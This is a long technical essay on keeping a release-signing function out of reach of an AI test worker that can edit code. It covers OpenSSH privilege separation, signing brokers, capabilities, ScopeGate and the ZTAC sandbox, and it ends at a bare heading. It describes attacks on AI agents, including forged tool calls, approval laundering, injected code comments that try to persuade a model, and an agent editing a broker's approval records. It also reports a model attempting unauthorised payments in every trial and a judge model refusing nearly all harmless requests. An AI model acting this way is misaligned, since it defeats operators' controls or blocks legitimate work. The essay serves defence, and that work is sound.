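A project that restricts who can edit or deploy `sign_release` may still miss a way for the test worker to change it. The project can limit what an altered version could do by moving the signing key to a program the worker cannot change, and by running any code the worker might change with none of the release agent's permissions.

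### How OpenSSH divides a login server

OpenSSH lets people log in to other computers over a network. Its server processes data from strangers but also needs administrator rights, for example to prove its identity with a private key. When one process both handled that data and held those rights, a bug in the data-handling code could give a stranger control of the whole machine.

*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes dividing the server using privilege separation. For each connection, a privileged process called the monitor starts a child process with no special permissions. The child runs under an otherwise unused account, sees an empty read-only folder as its entire file system, and handles all the network traffic. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends the monitor a request. The monitor checks that the request is allowed at that point, performs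 the operation and returns the result.

The monitor allows different requests as the login proceeds. At first, the child may request only the parameters of a key exchange and a signature that proves the server's identity, each once. It may then check only whether a user name is valid, and after that whether a password or other proof is correct. If the child requests anything else, the monitor shuts down. The child can get a signature, but no request returns the private key.

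Provos and colleagues found that 67.7 per cent of OpenSSH's lines, including outside libraries, ran in the unprivileged child process, while 32.3 per cent kept their privileges. For OpenSSH's own code, the split was 75 to 25. If errors are spread evenly, which is a large assumption, about two-thirds of them would no longer give an attacker special permissions. The researchers call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate. About 59 per cent of the privileged lines came from outside libraries for encryption and authentication, so much of the remaining risk was in code that the OpenSSH developers did not write.

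The researchers also considered five known flaws. Three had let someone take over the machine without logging in, and two had let a logged-in user become administrator. They concluded that privilege separation would have contained all five, based on which process would run the faulty code, but they do not report repeating the attacks. This is still stronger evidence than the line count, particularly because some of the flaws were discovered only after the researchers had built the new design. One was in a compression library, so reviewing OpenSSH's own code could not have found it.

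Privilege separation changed about 2 per cent of OpenSSH's existing code, added about 3,000 lines and had no noticeable effect on speed. OpenSSH's documentation now describes it as mandatory.

The design assumes that an attacker may gain complete control of the child, which is much like letting the attacker rewrite it. But the monitor and the child come from the same program, so anyone who could edit that program's file would control both. The unprivileged child cannot edit it because it has no write access to any files, but the test worker can write to the file that contains `sign_release`. The part of `sign_release` that uses the key therefore has to be a separate program, stored where the worker cannot write.

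### Rebuilding `sign_release`

The project can split the function into a preparer and a broker. The preparer, which the worker might be able to edit, formats the signing request. The broker holds the key, checks the request and signs it. The worker can then rewrite at most the preparer, whereas in the original service form it could rewrite the process that held the key.

If the preparer ran inside the release agent's process, an edited version would have all the agent's permissions, as in the library form. The preparer therefore needs its own account, no network access, and no permissions except to read the file it receives and send requests to the broker. A release then works as follows:

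1. The release agent starts the preparer and gives it read-only access to the file.
2. The preparer sends the broker a signing request.
3. The broker checks the request, signs the file and returns the signature.
4. The release agent uses the project's public key to check the signature against its own copy of the file, and then publishes both.

If the preparer is the only thing the worker can change that another principal runs, the worker's extended authority is now:

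E(test worker) = {report results} ∪ E(preparer) = {report results, request signatures}

The worker can no longer read the key or publish to the download site. An edited preparer cannot disclose the key because it never receives it, although a flaw in the broker could still expose the key. The agent checks the signature in step 4, so an edited preparer cannot get it to accept a missing or invalid one. The preparer can still block the release by returning nothing.

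The worker can still misuse the key if the broker signs everything it receives, because the edited preparer can send the broker a file that the worker chose. The project would then have to revoke that signature, but would not have to replace the key.

### What the broker has to check

The broker should check who is asking, what they want signed, what the signature is for and how many signatures they have already had.

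On one machine, the broker can use the operating system to identify which account sent a request, and refuse requests that come directly from the test worker. This does not help if the worker has edited the preparer, because the edited version runs under the same account as the original. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, found a similar limit in a broker they built for AI agents. Its tokens work only for the workload that received them, and it accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. But it accepted a stolen token from an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity, as the researchers had said it would. An attacker who edits the preparer does not need to steal a token, because the edited version already has the right identity.

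The content check does the most to prevent a harmful signature. The broker compares the file with a record of what the project has approved for release. It should make its own copy of the file and hash that copy, because otherwise the preparer could send one file with the hash of another.

The worker must also be unable to influence what goes into the record. If the build job that writes the record loads helper scripts the worker can edit, the worker could get a malicious file into both the build and the record, and the broker would sign the file because it matched the record.

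The broker should include the product, version and release type in what it signs, and users' computers should check them. Otherwise, somebody could present a signed test version as a production release. Cline's nightly token could publish production versions because nothing restricted it to nightly ones.

The broker can usually limit signatures to one for each approved release, but it has to count them across all connections. OpenSSH's monitor allows the child one signature before login, and a stranger can get another by reconnecting. A limit cannot prevent the first harmful signature, though requests beyond the limit can alert the maintainers. The broker could also shut down after an invalid request, as OpenSSH's monitor does, but an edited preparer could then stop every release by sending one.

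Because these checks make the broker more complicated and it now holds the project's most valuable secret, the project should keep it small enough to review thoroughly. OpenSSH's monitor had about 900 lines of its own code, although the privileged process also relied on several thousand lines of other code. Anyone who can update the broker gains the authority that the editor of `sign_release` used to have, so very few people should have permission to update it.

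### CoreBreak and requests that no model made

A broker also has to check where a request came from. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi of the company Stealth presented a group of flaws they call CoreBreak. According to The Hacker News (2026), the vulnerable software accepted data formatted as a tool call without checking that a model had produced it. In several attacks, the model never ran, so its instructions and the filters on its output had no effect.

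The flaws had different conditions and repairs:

| Product | What the attacker needed | What the software wrongly accepted | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | An account that could send requests to the agent | A tool call that the attacker had put in the request | The server rejects tool calls supplied by callers |
| Google's Agent Development Kit, confirmation step | A way to alter or add to the session's history | A forged human approval | The software compares the approval with the original call |
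| Google's Agent Development Kit, resumable sessions | A way to submit a function call as a user | The submitted call | The software rejects function calls in users' messages |
| Vercel's packages for running Codex and OpenCode | Code already running in the agent's sandbox | A request from a process that looked like an approved helper | The software requires a one-time authorisation for the exact tool and input |

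The Vercel case is closest to the test worker. The host gave the agent tools from outside the sandbox that could look up secrets or deploy software, while malicious code, perhaps from a software package, could be running inside it. A relay acted as a broker, passing requests from the sandbox to the host. Its caller check was weak because it identified its approved helper by a path on the process's command line, which other code could imitate.

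Vercel's fix relies on a check in the relay rather than a better description of the helper. The relay now accepts a request only if it matches a tool call that the relay has detected in the model's output, and each match works only once and for a short time. Code in the sandbox may still be able to send the request, but it cannot choose a different tool or input.

The signing broker should similarly match each request to a release that the release agent has started, using a message that the preparer cannot alter. An edited preparer could then get a signature only while a release was under way, and only for that release's file. The content check is still needed because a misled model can produce a genuine tool call for the wrong file.

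The vendors changed their software in response, which is good evidence that the flaws were real, but The Hacker News found nothing in the advisories about whether anyone had exploited the flaws against a working system. The damage would also have depended on the agent's tools, since an attacker would have gained nothing from an agent without sensitive ones.

Amazon left a similar shortcut in Strands, an open-source library for building agents. If the latest message in a conversation contains a tool call, Strands runs the tool without calling the model. The researchers said that Amazon considered it the customer's job to keep untrusted people from writing such messages, and its documentation now warns developers about this. That position is reasonable because the library's maintainers can't know whom each application trusts, but it requires every developer to get the check right.

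### Hardy's capability remedy

Tymshare's compiler went wrong because the user supplied a file's name and the compiler supplied the permission to write to it. Hardy's remedy is to combine the name and the permission in a single capability. The system would give the compiler a capability to the statistics file, and the user would give it a capability to the debugging output file. To send the output to the billing file, the user would need a capability to that file, which an ordinary user would not have.

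The compiler would no longer have to choose between its two authorities. It would write statistics using the capability it already had and debugging output using the one from the user. It would not need any file names, and the system would not need to check a list of permissions.

Hardy also considered this approach simpler. Tymshare's rule for when a program could open a file had grown to fourteen "and"s and "or"s. He had expected capabilities to take up most of a system's storage, but capability-based systems were usually smaller than the alternatives because capabilities replaced so many special mechanisms. He was a senior architect at Key Logic and had worked on KeyKOS, an operating system built on capabilities, so he was not a neutral judge. He also warned that systems which added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes had the disadvantages of both.

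A Unix file descriptor is close to a capability. It is a reference that the operating system gives a program when the program opens a file, and the program can pass it to another process. OpenSSH's monitor passes its child a descriptor for a terminal that the child could not have opened itself. The release agent can likewise open the file to be signed and pass the preparer a read-only descriptor, so the preparer needs no access to the folder.

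### Why access lists lose track of who asked

Most systems instead use access control lists, which record who may use each object and how. *ACLs Don't* (Close, 2009), a report from HP Laboratories, argues that this model cannot make correct decisions when more than two principals are involved, because the information it needs is lost when one principal passes a message to another.

In Hardy's example, a compiler can write either its own statistics or a user's debugging output to the statistics file. Both requests come from the same program and concern the same file, so an access list must allow both or refuse both. To distinguish them, the system would have to know who chose the file, and the compiler's request does not include that.

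Close finds the same fault behind two common attacks on websites. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The request appears to come from the visitor, and the site cannot distinguish it from one the visitor chose to send. In clickjacking, a page tricks the visitor into clicking a button that belongs to another site.

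One possible fix is to trace a request back through the programs that led to it. In an email quoted by van Kesteren (2009), Close argues that this fails in browsers because they track only the site that code belongs to. Several companies may supply parts of one page, but the browser treats all the parts as belonging to the same site. The library form has the same problem, because an edited `sign_release` runs in the same process and under the same account as the rest of the release agent.

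The argument applies to access lists used on their own. A system can add some of the missing information to its requests, as Vercel does with one-time authorisations and Amazon does when a customer limits a role to requests made for a particular account. But each addition covers only the requests its designers had in mind, and someone has to remember to include it. Capabilities link each request to its permission automatically.

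### What capabilities do not prevent

Even with capabilities, a deputy can do something harmful on behalf of its caller. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove this for a small programming language in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They consider a program safe if, for every object the attacker wants to change, either the attacker cannot influence what the program writes there or the attacker could have written the same thing directly.

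Capabilities prevent attacks in which the attacker has to give the deputy access to the target, as in Hardy's story, but not what Rajani and colleagues call a value attack, in which the deputy already has access to the right object and the attacker controls what it writes there. A broker that signs any file it receives is similarly vulnerable, because it uses the correct key but the edited preparer determines what it signs.

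Rajani and colleagues also study a defence that tracks whose data has influenced each value and keeps low-trust data out of protected objects. If it also tracks influence on the program's decisions, it prevents every confused-deputy attack in their programming language, but the program does more work as it runs. Applied strictly, this defence would stop a broker from signing anything that a low-trust preparer had influenced. The researchers let programmers mark places where such influence is intended, such as when calculating a user's bill from the program that the user submitted. Their definition of safety does not cover those places. The broker's signing step would probably have to be one of them, so its safety would still depend on the content check.

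### Passing a capability to changed code

Hardy's remedy assumes that the compiler's own code is intact. The system lets a program use any capability it holds, regardless of who wrote or changed the program. If the test worker has edited the preparer function, the edited version can therefore do everything the original could do with the capability it receives, whatever the release agent meant it for.

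A capability system can prevent the edit by not giving the worker a capability to write to the function's code. This is equivalent to removing write permission from an ordinary file, and it doesn't help if the worker can still change the code some other way. Once the code has changed, a capability system can only limit the damage to what the function can do with the capabilities it already holds and those its callers pass to it. Ordinary Unix permissions set no such limit when the function runs as a library.

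The value of least privilege therefore depends on the kind of attack. In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (Miller, 2026), a mailing-list discussion, Alan Karp defines a confused deputy as one that "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else" and argues that least privilege has nothing to do with the problem. This fits Hardy's compiler, which needed permission to write to the statistics file and could still use that permission for the wrong output. If somebody has edited the function, however, they control all its choices, and it no longer matters who named the file. Capabilities then protect mainly through least privilege, by limiting what the function can access.

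Hardy's capabilities are references that the operating system controls, but a capability sent over a network is often a token, which is data that anyone who has it can copy. Miller counts macaroons, which are tokens that any holder can restrict further but nobody can broaden, as close to capabilities. If an edited function receives a token and has any way to communicate with the worker, it can pass the worker a copy. The broker can reduce the harm by accepting the token only from a particular workload or only once.

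### One call with two kinds of permission

Suppose the maintainers have approved version 4.2 and the test worker has edited the preparer. The signing service allows each caller ten signatures an hour.

In the first arrangement, the release agent gives the preparer a broad token. For the next 24 hours, anyone who has it can sign any file and publish to the download site.

In the second, the release agent contacts the broker before it starts the preparer. It sends the file's hash and states that the signature is for the production release of version 4.2. The broker checks this against the approved record and issues a permission to sign that file once within five minutes. The agent then passes the permission to the preparer.

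| What the edited preparer tries | With the broad token | With the single-use permission |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the approved file | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Sign a file that the worker chose | Succeeds | Fails because the hash does not match |
| Ask for another signature the next day | Succeeds while the token is valid | Fails because the permission is spent or has expired |
| Publish a file | Succeeds | Fails because the permission covers only signing |
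| Give the worker a copy | The worker can do all of the above | The worker can at most sign the approved file, once |
| Return no signature | Delays the release | Delays the release |

With the broad token, the worker could get up to 240 signatures on files of its choice in 24 hours, but with the single-use permission it could get none. The preparer's code is equally unprotected in both arrangements, which differ only in what the release agent gives that code.

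The single-use permission works because the release agent chooses the file. If the preparer could request the permission, an edited version could request one for a different file, and only the broker's content check could block it. The preparer also has to run outside the agent's process, because edited code running inside that process could request more permissions as the agent.

The preparer now does very little, because the release agent already supplies the file's hash and the purpose of the signature. The project might do better to have the agent call the broker directly, which would remove the editable code. The split is more useful when the low-trust part does substantial work, as OpenSSH's child process does.

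Dantuluri and Sundi measured a similar difference in a simulated system with 8,100 possible actions. In each of 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised agent with a broad token could perform all of them, compared with an average of 1.5 when its tokens were limited to its task. The size of the gap reflects how the researchers built the simulation, so we shouldn't expect the same ratio elsewhere. More generally, a broad token becomes more dangerous as the system grows, while a narrow one does not.

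Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, so speed is not a good reason to keep broad tokens. Running the broker and managing workload identities would probably be a much greater burden than the checks. The researchers did not test the broker with a live model or inside an existing agent framework. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released their test code.

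### A check on every tool call

Many agents still have the equivalent of the broad token. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines what happens between a model's request for a tool and the tool running. The paper uses "capability gating" to mean choosing which tools the model may use, which differs from Hardy's sense of "capability". This gating does not limit which objects a tool may act on, so an agent with a refund tool, for instance, might be able to send any amount to any account.

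The paper examines specific versions of the public source code for LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All of them limit which tools a model can use, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy and refuses any call the policy doesn't allow. Developers can add such a check themselves, and Stripe's remote service, which the audit did not cover, may have one. Dantuluri and Sundi independently reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph by running it with a scripted agent.

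Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is an ordinary program that checks each call in five stages:

1. The policy must list the tool.
2. Restricted values, such as the account that receives a payment, must be on an approved list.
3. Any amount of money must be a valid number within a set limit.
4. Where the policy requires it, a call that changes something must carry a trusted key that helps prevent accidental repeats.
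5. ScopeGate refuses any call that has not passed every check, including one that causes an error.

The policy must come from the people who run the system, and none of it may come from a model's output, even indirectly. Otherwise an attacker who misled the model could change both the request and the rule for judging it.

The main demonstration used a fixed tool call that would redirect a merchant's payments to an attacker's account. LangChain's normal process executed the call on a simulated payment system, while ScopeGate blocked it. ScopeGate also blocked all 48 of the paper's prepared bypass attempts. In another test, a model had 40 tries and could see the reasons for earlier refusals. It made 29 unauthorised calls, all of which ScopeGate blocked. When the language model Latam-GPT acted as a payment agent, it attempted an unauthorised payment in all ten trials, and ScopeGate blocked each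 one. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

These results show that a simple check can stop calls that clearly break a policy, but ScopeGate's author also designed the tests, so they don't show that it is hard to bypass in general. Ten legitimate calls are also too few to show how often it would interfere with normal work. The tests did find a serious error in an earlier version, whose comparison with the limit let through an amount that was not a number. A signing broker could easily contain a similar mistake.

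ScopeGate's threat model states that "the adversary controls content, not code", so it does not cover an edited `sign_release`. Like the guardrails that Pasquini and colleagues examined, ScopeGate would allow the release agent's legitimate call and would not check what the edited function did next.

Mellafe Zuvic suggests that ScopeGate can run inside the application, as a separate process beside it, or at a central gateway, and that all three are equally secure if every call that changes something has to pass through ScopeGate. Edited code can break that condition. The tests ran ScopeGate inside the application, where an edited function would share its process and could bypass or alter it. To limit an edited function, the check has to run in a separate process between the function and the key, where the broker is. ScopeGate's approved lists and refusal by default would also be useful there,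 as long as the worker cannot change the policy.

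## Checking that the code that runs is the code that was approved

Keeping the key in a broker limits the harm an altered `sign_release` can do, but the release agent may still run the test worker's code. The project can try to prevent this by having the agent check, before each call, that the function is the version a maintainer approved. The check usually finds the function by a name, such as a file path, and the agent later runs whatever that name refers to. If the name comes to refer to something else after the check passes, the agent runs the wrong code.

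### How names and objects come apart

Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, argues that many of the attacks disclosed against coding agents in 2025 and 2026 share this cause. The software checks a name, and a later step turns the name into an object, which is the thing that actually takes effect. The paper lists five places where the two can differ:

| What the software checks | What takes effect | How they can differ |
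|---|---|---|
| A file path | The file that the system opens | The path is a link that leads to another file |
| A command | What the program does with all its options | An option makes a seemingly read-only program write files or run other programs |
| A project folder | Code that Git, the version-control program, runs | The folder's own settings name programs for Git to run |
| A file that the agent may write | A program that another tool runs later | An editor or another agent treats the file as a task or hook |
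| A person's approval | The operation that finally runs | Somebody changes the file or the request after the approval |

An approval can fail in this way without an attacker. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested Claude Code in a repository with a hook that added every changed file to each commit (a saved set of changes). The operator approved one exact commit command. Claude Code ran that command unchanged, but in 9 of 20 runs the commit included an edit the operator had not approved.

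Wang then built a token that ties an approval to a person, agent, session, tool, set of arguments, scope and expiry time. In the tests, it stopped other agents and later sessions from reusing an approval. It made no significant difference against the hook, which changes what the command does without changing any of those details. The working draft covers only one harness, and Wang planted the hook, so the 45 per cent rate is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. But an approval to call `sign_release` would have the same weakness, because the call looks identical after the test worker edits the function.

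### Changes between the check and the use

Even if a check finds the right object, its result can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) defines this flaw for agents that operate web browsers. The page changes between the agent's check and its click, so the click lands on something other than what the agent chose. The release agent has the same problem if it checks the `sign_release` file and then loads it by name, because the test worker can replace the file in between.

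Researchers have studied these races in ordinary software for decades but have rarely studied them in agents. A July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, found only two such papers, one on agents in general and one on browser agents.

In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Lilienthal and Hong hand-labelled 66 tasks from an existing benchmark, each needing at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an early call read something that could change before a later call relied on it. The tasks involved things like email, calendars and banking rather than loading code, so the result shows that agents' work often has this structure, but it doesn't show that attackers can often replace the functions agents call.

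Their defences helped only a little. Rewriting the user's request cut the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor caught 25 per cent of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14 per cent of those in the agent's own plans. Combining two tool calls into one worked better, cutting the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in a set of workplace-chat tasks. The gap fell by a similar amount when they used all three defences on the full benchmark. With all three defences, the share of runs with a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 per cent. The 12 per cent is far below the share they labelled vulnerable by hand, probably because it counts only what the monitor detected.

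A shorter gap between checking the code and running it makes the attack harder, but an attacker who can keep trying may still succeed. For a small file like `sign_release`, the harness can remove the gap by reading the file into memory once, checking that copy and running the same copy. Replacing the file on disk then doesn't affect the call, as long as the test worker cannot alter the harness's memory.

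### What each kind of check establishes

The harness also needs something to compare the copy with, or another reason to trust it. Projects mostly rely on four methods. A content hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice make a different file with the same value.

| Method | What it establishes | Who can authorise an update | Dependencies and settings |
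|---|---|---|---|
| File permissions | Only certain accounts could have changed the file | Anyone who can write to the file or replace it | Safe only if each has equally strict permissions |
| Read-only deployment | The files are the ones that somebody deployed | Anyone who can deploy a new copy | Covers what is in the deployed copy, but nothing the program fetches from elsewhere |
| Pinned content hash | The contents are exactly those that somebody approved | Anyone who can change the stored hash | Covers only files that have a hash of their own or are inside a bundle that has one |
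| Signature | Somebody with the signing key approved the contents | Anyone who can use the key | Covers only what the signer included |

File permissions take the least work, but they don't show whether someone with permission made a harmful change. Read-only deployment means building a complete copy of the agent's code and running it from storage that no running workload can write to. This protects many files at once, but it also preserves a bad version if the deployment job has already installed one.

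A pinned hash detects a bad version because the contents won't match, but every legitimate update needs a new hash, which can delay urgent fixes. Signatures avoid this delay because the agent can accept any version that a trusted key has signed, but this includes old versions with known flaws unless the agent also checks the version number.

The project must not use its release-signing key to approve `sign_release` itself. If it did, an edited version that ran once could sign further edited versions, and the agent would accept them all. The maintainers need a separate key to approve the function, stored where neither the function nor its editor can use it.

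These checks suit the library form. In the service form, whatever starts the service has to check the code, because the agent never sees it.

### Pinning `sign_release`

Suppose the release agent uses the library form and a maintainer has reviewed `sign_release`. The maintainer calculates the file's hash and stores it in settings that the test worker cannot change. For each release, the harness then does the following:

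1. It reads the file into memory once.
2. It calculates the hash of that copy.
3. It compares the result with the stored hash.
4. If they match, it runs the copy. Otherwise it stops the release and alerts a maintainer.

If the worker edits the file, the hash changes and the edited code never runs. The worker can still block releases this way, but it cannot reach the key.

Now suppose `sign_release` loads a helper, `format_request`, from a folder the test worker can write to, and the helper reads its settings from a file in the same folder.

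| What the worker changes | Does the hash of `sign_release` match? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `sign_release` | No | The release stops |
| `format_request` | Yes | The edited helper runs with all the release agent's permissions |
| Which folder Python searches first | Yes | A different helper with the same name runs |
| The helper's settings | Yes | The approved code runs with the worker's settings |

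In the second row, the harness confirms that `sign_release` is unchanged, but the function then calls code that nobody checked. E(test worker) still contains the signing key and permission to publish, because the hash removed only the arrow that ran through `sign_release`.

To cover everything, let L(f) be all the files that f loads or reads as settings. The set that needs pinning, C(f), is the smallest set that contains f and, for every file g in it, everything in L(g). In this example:

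C(`sign_release`) = {`sign_release`, `format_request`, the settings file}

The maintainer can list the name and hash of each file in C and pin the hash of the list. The harness must load only listed files, and only from the copies it checked. Otherwise, a new file in a folder that is searched earlier could still be loaded instead of a helper. In practice, the list would also include Python and its libraries, which can contain thousands of files. A read-only copy of the whole installation, with one pinned hash, is probably easier to maintain.

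Python normally saves a compiled copy of each module and runs that copy later if the source file appears unchanged. A hash of the source does not cover the compiled copy, so the harness should either ignore compiled copies or check them too.

GitHub Actions has the same problem with dependencies. A workflow can call an action, a reusable step that someone else may maintain, and pin it to the hash of an exact commit. GitHub (2025) recommends pinning and lets administrators make workflows fail if they use an unpinned action. But *github actions package manager* (2025) points out that the hash pins only the outer action, which may call a second action by a name that the second action's owner can point to new code.

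A pinned action can also run unapproved code through the packages it installs. Palo Alto Networks' *Unpinnable Actions* describes a pinned action that installs an npm package without fixing its version. An attacker who changes the package can run code in every workflow that uses the action, even though the action's hash is still correct.

According to Classmethod's *Securely Pinning Action Versions in GitHub Actions*, GitHub announced in March 2026 that it planned to let workflows lock nested actions too, with a release due by September. The lock would still not cover packages that an action's script downloads while it runs, unless the script itself pins their contents.

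*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* proposes a more complete check for agents' tools. A certificate for each tool records hashes of its source, compiled instructions and dependencies. It also restricts where the tool may load modules from and which environment variables it may receive. The system recalculates the hashes before every call and refuses to run a tool that has changed. This would have caught the edited `format_request`, as long as the dependency hash covered it. However, the certificate's signature uses a shared secret, so any program that can verify a certificate can also forge one. The tools therefore must not have access to the secret.

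### How ZTAC handles a request

Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), applies the distinction between names and objects to everything an agent does. It assumes that an attacker already controls the agent.

The agent runs in a cell, a sandbox from which it can do almost nothing directly. It can load its own software and contact a broker, but it cannot open the project's files, use the network or start other programs. The broker does these things for it if the policy allows them. Suppose the agent asks to read `config.txt`, which is really a link to a file of passwords:

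1. The broker authenticates the request by checking the cell's signature and making sure that nobody has sent the same request before.
2. It resolves the name by following the link to the password file, and notes the number that the file system uses to identify that file.
3. It applies the policy to the password file, ignoring the name the agent gave. The policy can allow the request, refuse it or require approval.
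4. If the request needs approval, the broker shows a reviewer that the agent wants to read the password file. After the reviewer approves, the agent sends the request again and the broker resolves it afresh. The approval counts only if the cell, request and file are all the same, and it works once within ten minutes.
5. The broker opens the file one folder at a time, refusing any links, and checks that it has reached the file it approved.
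6. It records the decision before acting and the result afterwards, in a signed log.

When an agent asks to run a program, the broker starts it in another sandbox that enforces the same rules about files. Otherwise, the agent could write a script to read a file that the broker would not let it read directly.

### The test against 74 attacks

Commey compared ZTAC with two simpler designs on a small Python project. The first was an allowlist, which limits the agent to certain commands, file paths and websites. The second added a sandbox, modelled on those in current products, around the commands the agent runs. An attack counted as successful only if it achieved its goal, such as obtaining a planted password. The last column shows requests that ZTAC held for a reviewer, who never responded.

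| Kind of attack | Attacks | Allowlist lost | Allowlist and sandbox lost | ZTAC lost | ZTAC held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching forbidden files | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Leaving files for other tools to run | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Using the network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Forging or repeating requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misusing approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
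| Bypassing the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **74** | **66** | **56** | **2** | **14** |

Both attacks that beat ZTAC disguised a secret so that the broker's search for secrets missed it, then sent it to a website that the policy allowed. Checking the website's identity cannot prevent this, because the request goes to an approved website.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates ZTAC's advantage. Eleven of the attacks forge requests or misuse approvals, and the simpler designs have no defence against either, although real products do ask for approval. The difference is still large without those eleven, since the allowlist with a sandbox failed to stop 45 of the remaining 63 attacks.

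The suite also imitated ten attacks that other researchers had disclosed. The allowlist alone stopped none of them, and adding the sandbox stopped four. ZTAC blocked seven and held the other three for review.

The eight attacks that leave files for other tools to run are the closest to `sign_release`. The command sandbox stopped none of them because the planted files run later, outside the sandbox. ZTAC did better because its rules list files that such tools are known to run, including editor tasks and hooks.

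That list does not include ordinary Python modules, and ZTAC allows access to any workspace file that no rule covers. With the default rules, a test worker in a cell could therefore edit `sign_release` if the file were in its workspace, and a release agent outside the cell would run the edited version. The project would have to add a rule for that file and for everything else in C(`sign_release`). Commey acknowledges that the list of rules needs constant maintenance. A coding agent also has to edit some files, such as tests and build scripts, so only a review of the change can catch a harmful edit to them.

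### What ZTAC costs

ZTAC completed 43 of 46 harmless operations and asked for approval eight times. It completed four of seven longer workflows, while both simpler designs completed everything. Of the three workflows that failed, one created a separate Python environment, one ran a build that started other programs, and one committed changes without first selecting them.

The ban on starting other programs is a serious limitation, since most large builds need to start them. Commey kept the ban because a program left running in the background could change files after a later check but before they are used. Allowing such builds would require a reliable way to stop every program that a request starts.

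The delay ZTAC adds is a smaller concern. A request that does nothing takes 4.0 milliseconds, mostly because the broker saves a record to prevent repeats, and the programs in the test took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer with ZTAC than without it. This is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to respond, although many agents sharing one broker would have to queue.

### Which parts of ZTAC matter

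Commey also removed ZTAC's defences to see which attacks would succeed. When the agent ran outside its cell, all ten attempts to bypass the broker succeeded. In one, the agent edited the broker's approval records to approve its own request.

Removing the approval step let 18 more attacks succeed, including 13 of the 14 that ZTAC had held. A reviewer who approved everything would probably produce a similar result. The study did not test how well people judge these requests, so saying that ZTAC blocked 58 attacks is more accurate than saying it stopped 72.

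Seven more attacks succeeded when the sandbox for programs lacked the file rules, five more when the rules applied to the requested name instead of the resolved file, and two more when approvals covered the exact request but not the file or the state of the repository. Wang's token binds approvals to the request in much the same way.

Opening files one folder at a time and banning background programs are overlapping defences, since each prevents an attacker from swapping a folder during a read. Removing either one alone changed nothing, but with both removed, the swap succeeded in all ten repeated trials. A test that removed only one defence at a time would have made both look unnecessary.

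### Flaws in the prototype and limits of the study

While building the tests and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC that its existing tests had missed. Seven were mismatches between a name and the object it referred to. In one, a reviewer approved reading a harmless certificate through a link. The agent then pointed the link at the password file, and the approval still worked. In another, the agent added a harmful file to a set of changes after a reviewer had approved committing them. Commey fixed these by tying each approval to the actual file or to the state of the repository. A third flaw let a file's name become part of the sandbox's rules and loosen them.

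Commey fixed all eight and added tests for them, so ZTAC's score of two losses is based partly on attacks that had already led to repairs. New attacks might succeed more often. Commey notes that extending the suite kept uncovering new ways for names and objects to differ, which suggests that more remain.

One person, Commey, designed the system, the attacks and the simpler designs it was compared with, and disclosed using AI tools to help with the software, analysis and text. The prototype runs only on macOS and uses a sandbox interface that Apple has deprecated. The tests used scripted requests instead of a real agent, which was reasonable for testing the barriers but doesn't show how well an agent would work within them. Commey has published the code and raw results, so other researchers can check them.

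ZTAC also has about 3,200 lines of trusted code, not counting libraries. That is more than three times as much as OpenSSH's monitor, so it is harder to review thoroughly.

### Having the agent read the code first

A project might instead rely on the release agent to read `sign_release` before calling it. An agent can catch an obvious change, such as new code that sends the key to an unfamiliar address. In He and colleagues' demonstration, Codex read the code of a dangerous server and refused to start it. A review can also find a harmful edit in a version that nobody has approved yet, which a hash check cannot do.

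However, reading has several weaknesses as a check before each call. If the model reads the file and the harness then loads it by name, the test worker can replace the file in between, and that gap may last several seconds while the model responds. The agent would also have to read everything in C(`sign_release`), since a harmless function can load a harmful helper.

Reading the code also exposes the release agent to text from the test worker, which it would not otherwise read before calling the function. The worker can use a comment to try to persuade the model that the code is safe or that it should do something else. The agent would read that comment while it had permission to publish.

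The code an agent reads may also differ from the code that runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports a July 2026 demonstration by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, in which a harmless-looking source file sat beside a malicious compiled program. The source file made the program look safe, but the computer ran the compiled program. An agent that reviews source code therefore needs evidence that the program was built from it.

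The source code itself can also be misleading. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* describes hidden control characters that make code appear on screen in a different order from the one the compiler follows. This is mainly a danger to human reviewers, since a model receives the characters themselves. A person who double-checks the model's review may therefore see the code in a different order from the one the model received.

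In the same paper, researchers tested a small language model as a judge of agents' actions. The model blocked all 132 attacks but also refused 118 of 120 harmless requests, which would make it useless in practice. The researchers expect larger models to do much better, and this one judged tool calls rather than reviewing functions. Still, a review before every release would need few false alarms as well as a high detection rate.

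Code review works better when someone proposes a change than when the agent is about to run the code. A separate agent without access to secrets can review the change and report to a maintainer, who pins the new version's hash if they approve it. The release agent then only has to compare the file's hash with the pinned one, and nothing the test worker writes can persuade it to accept a different file.

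### Thompson's compiler

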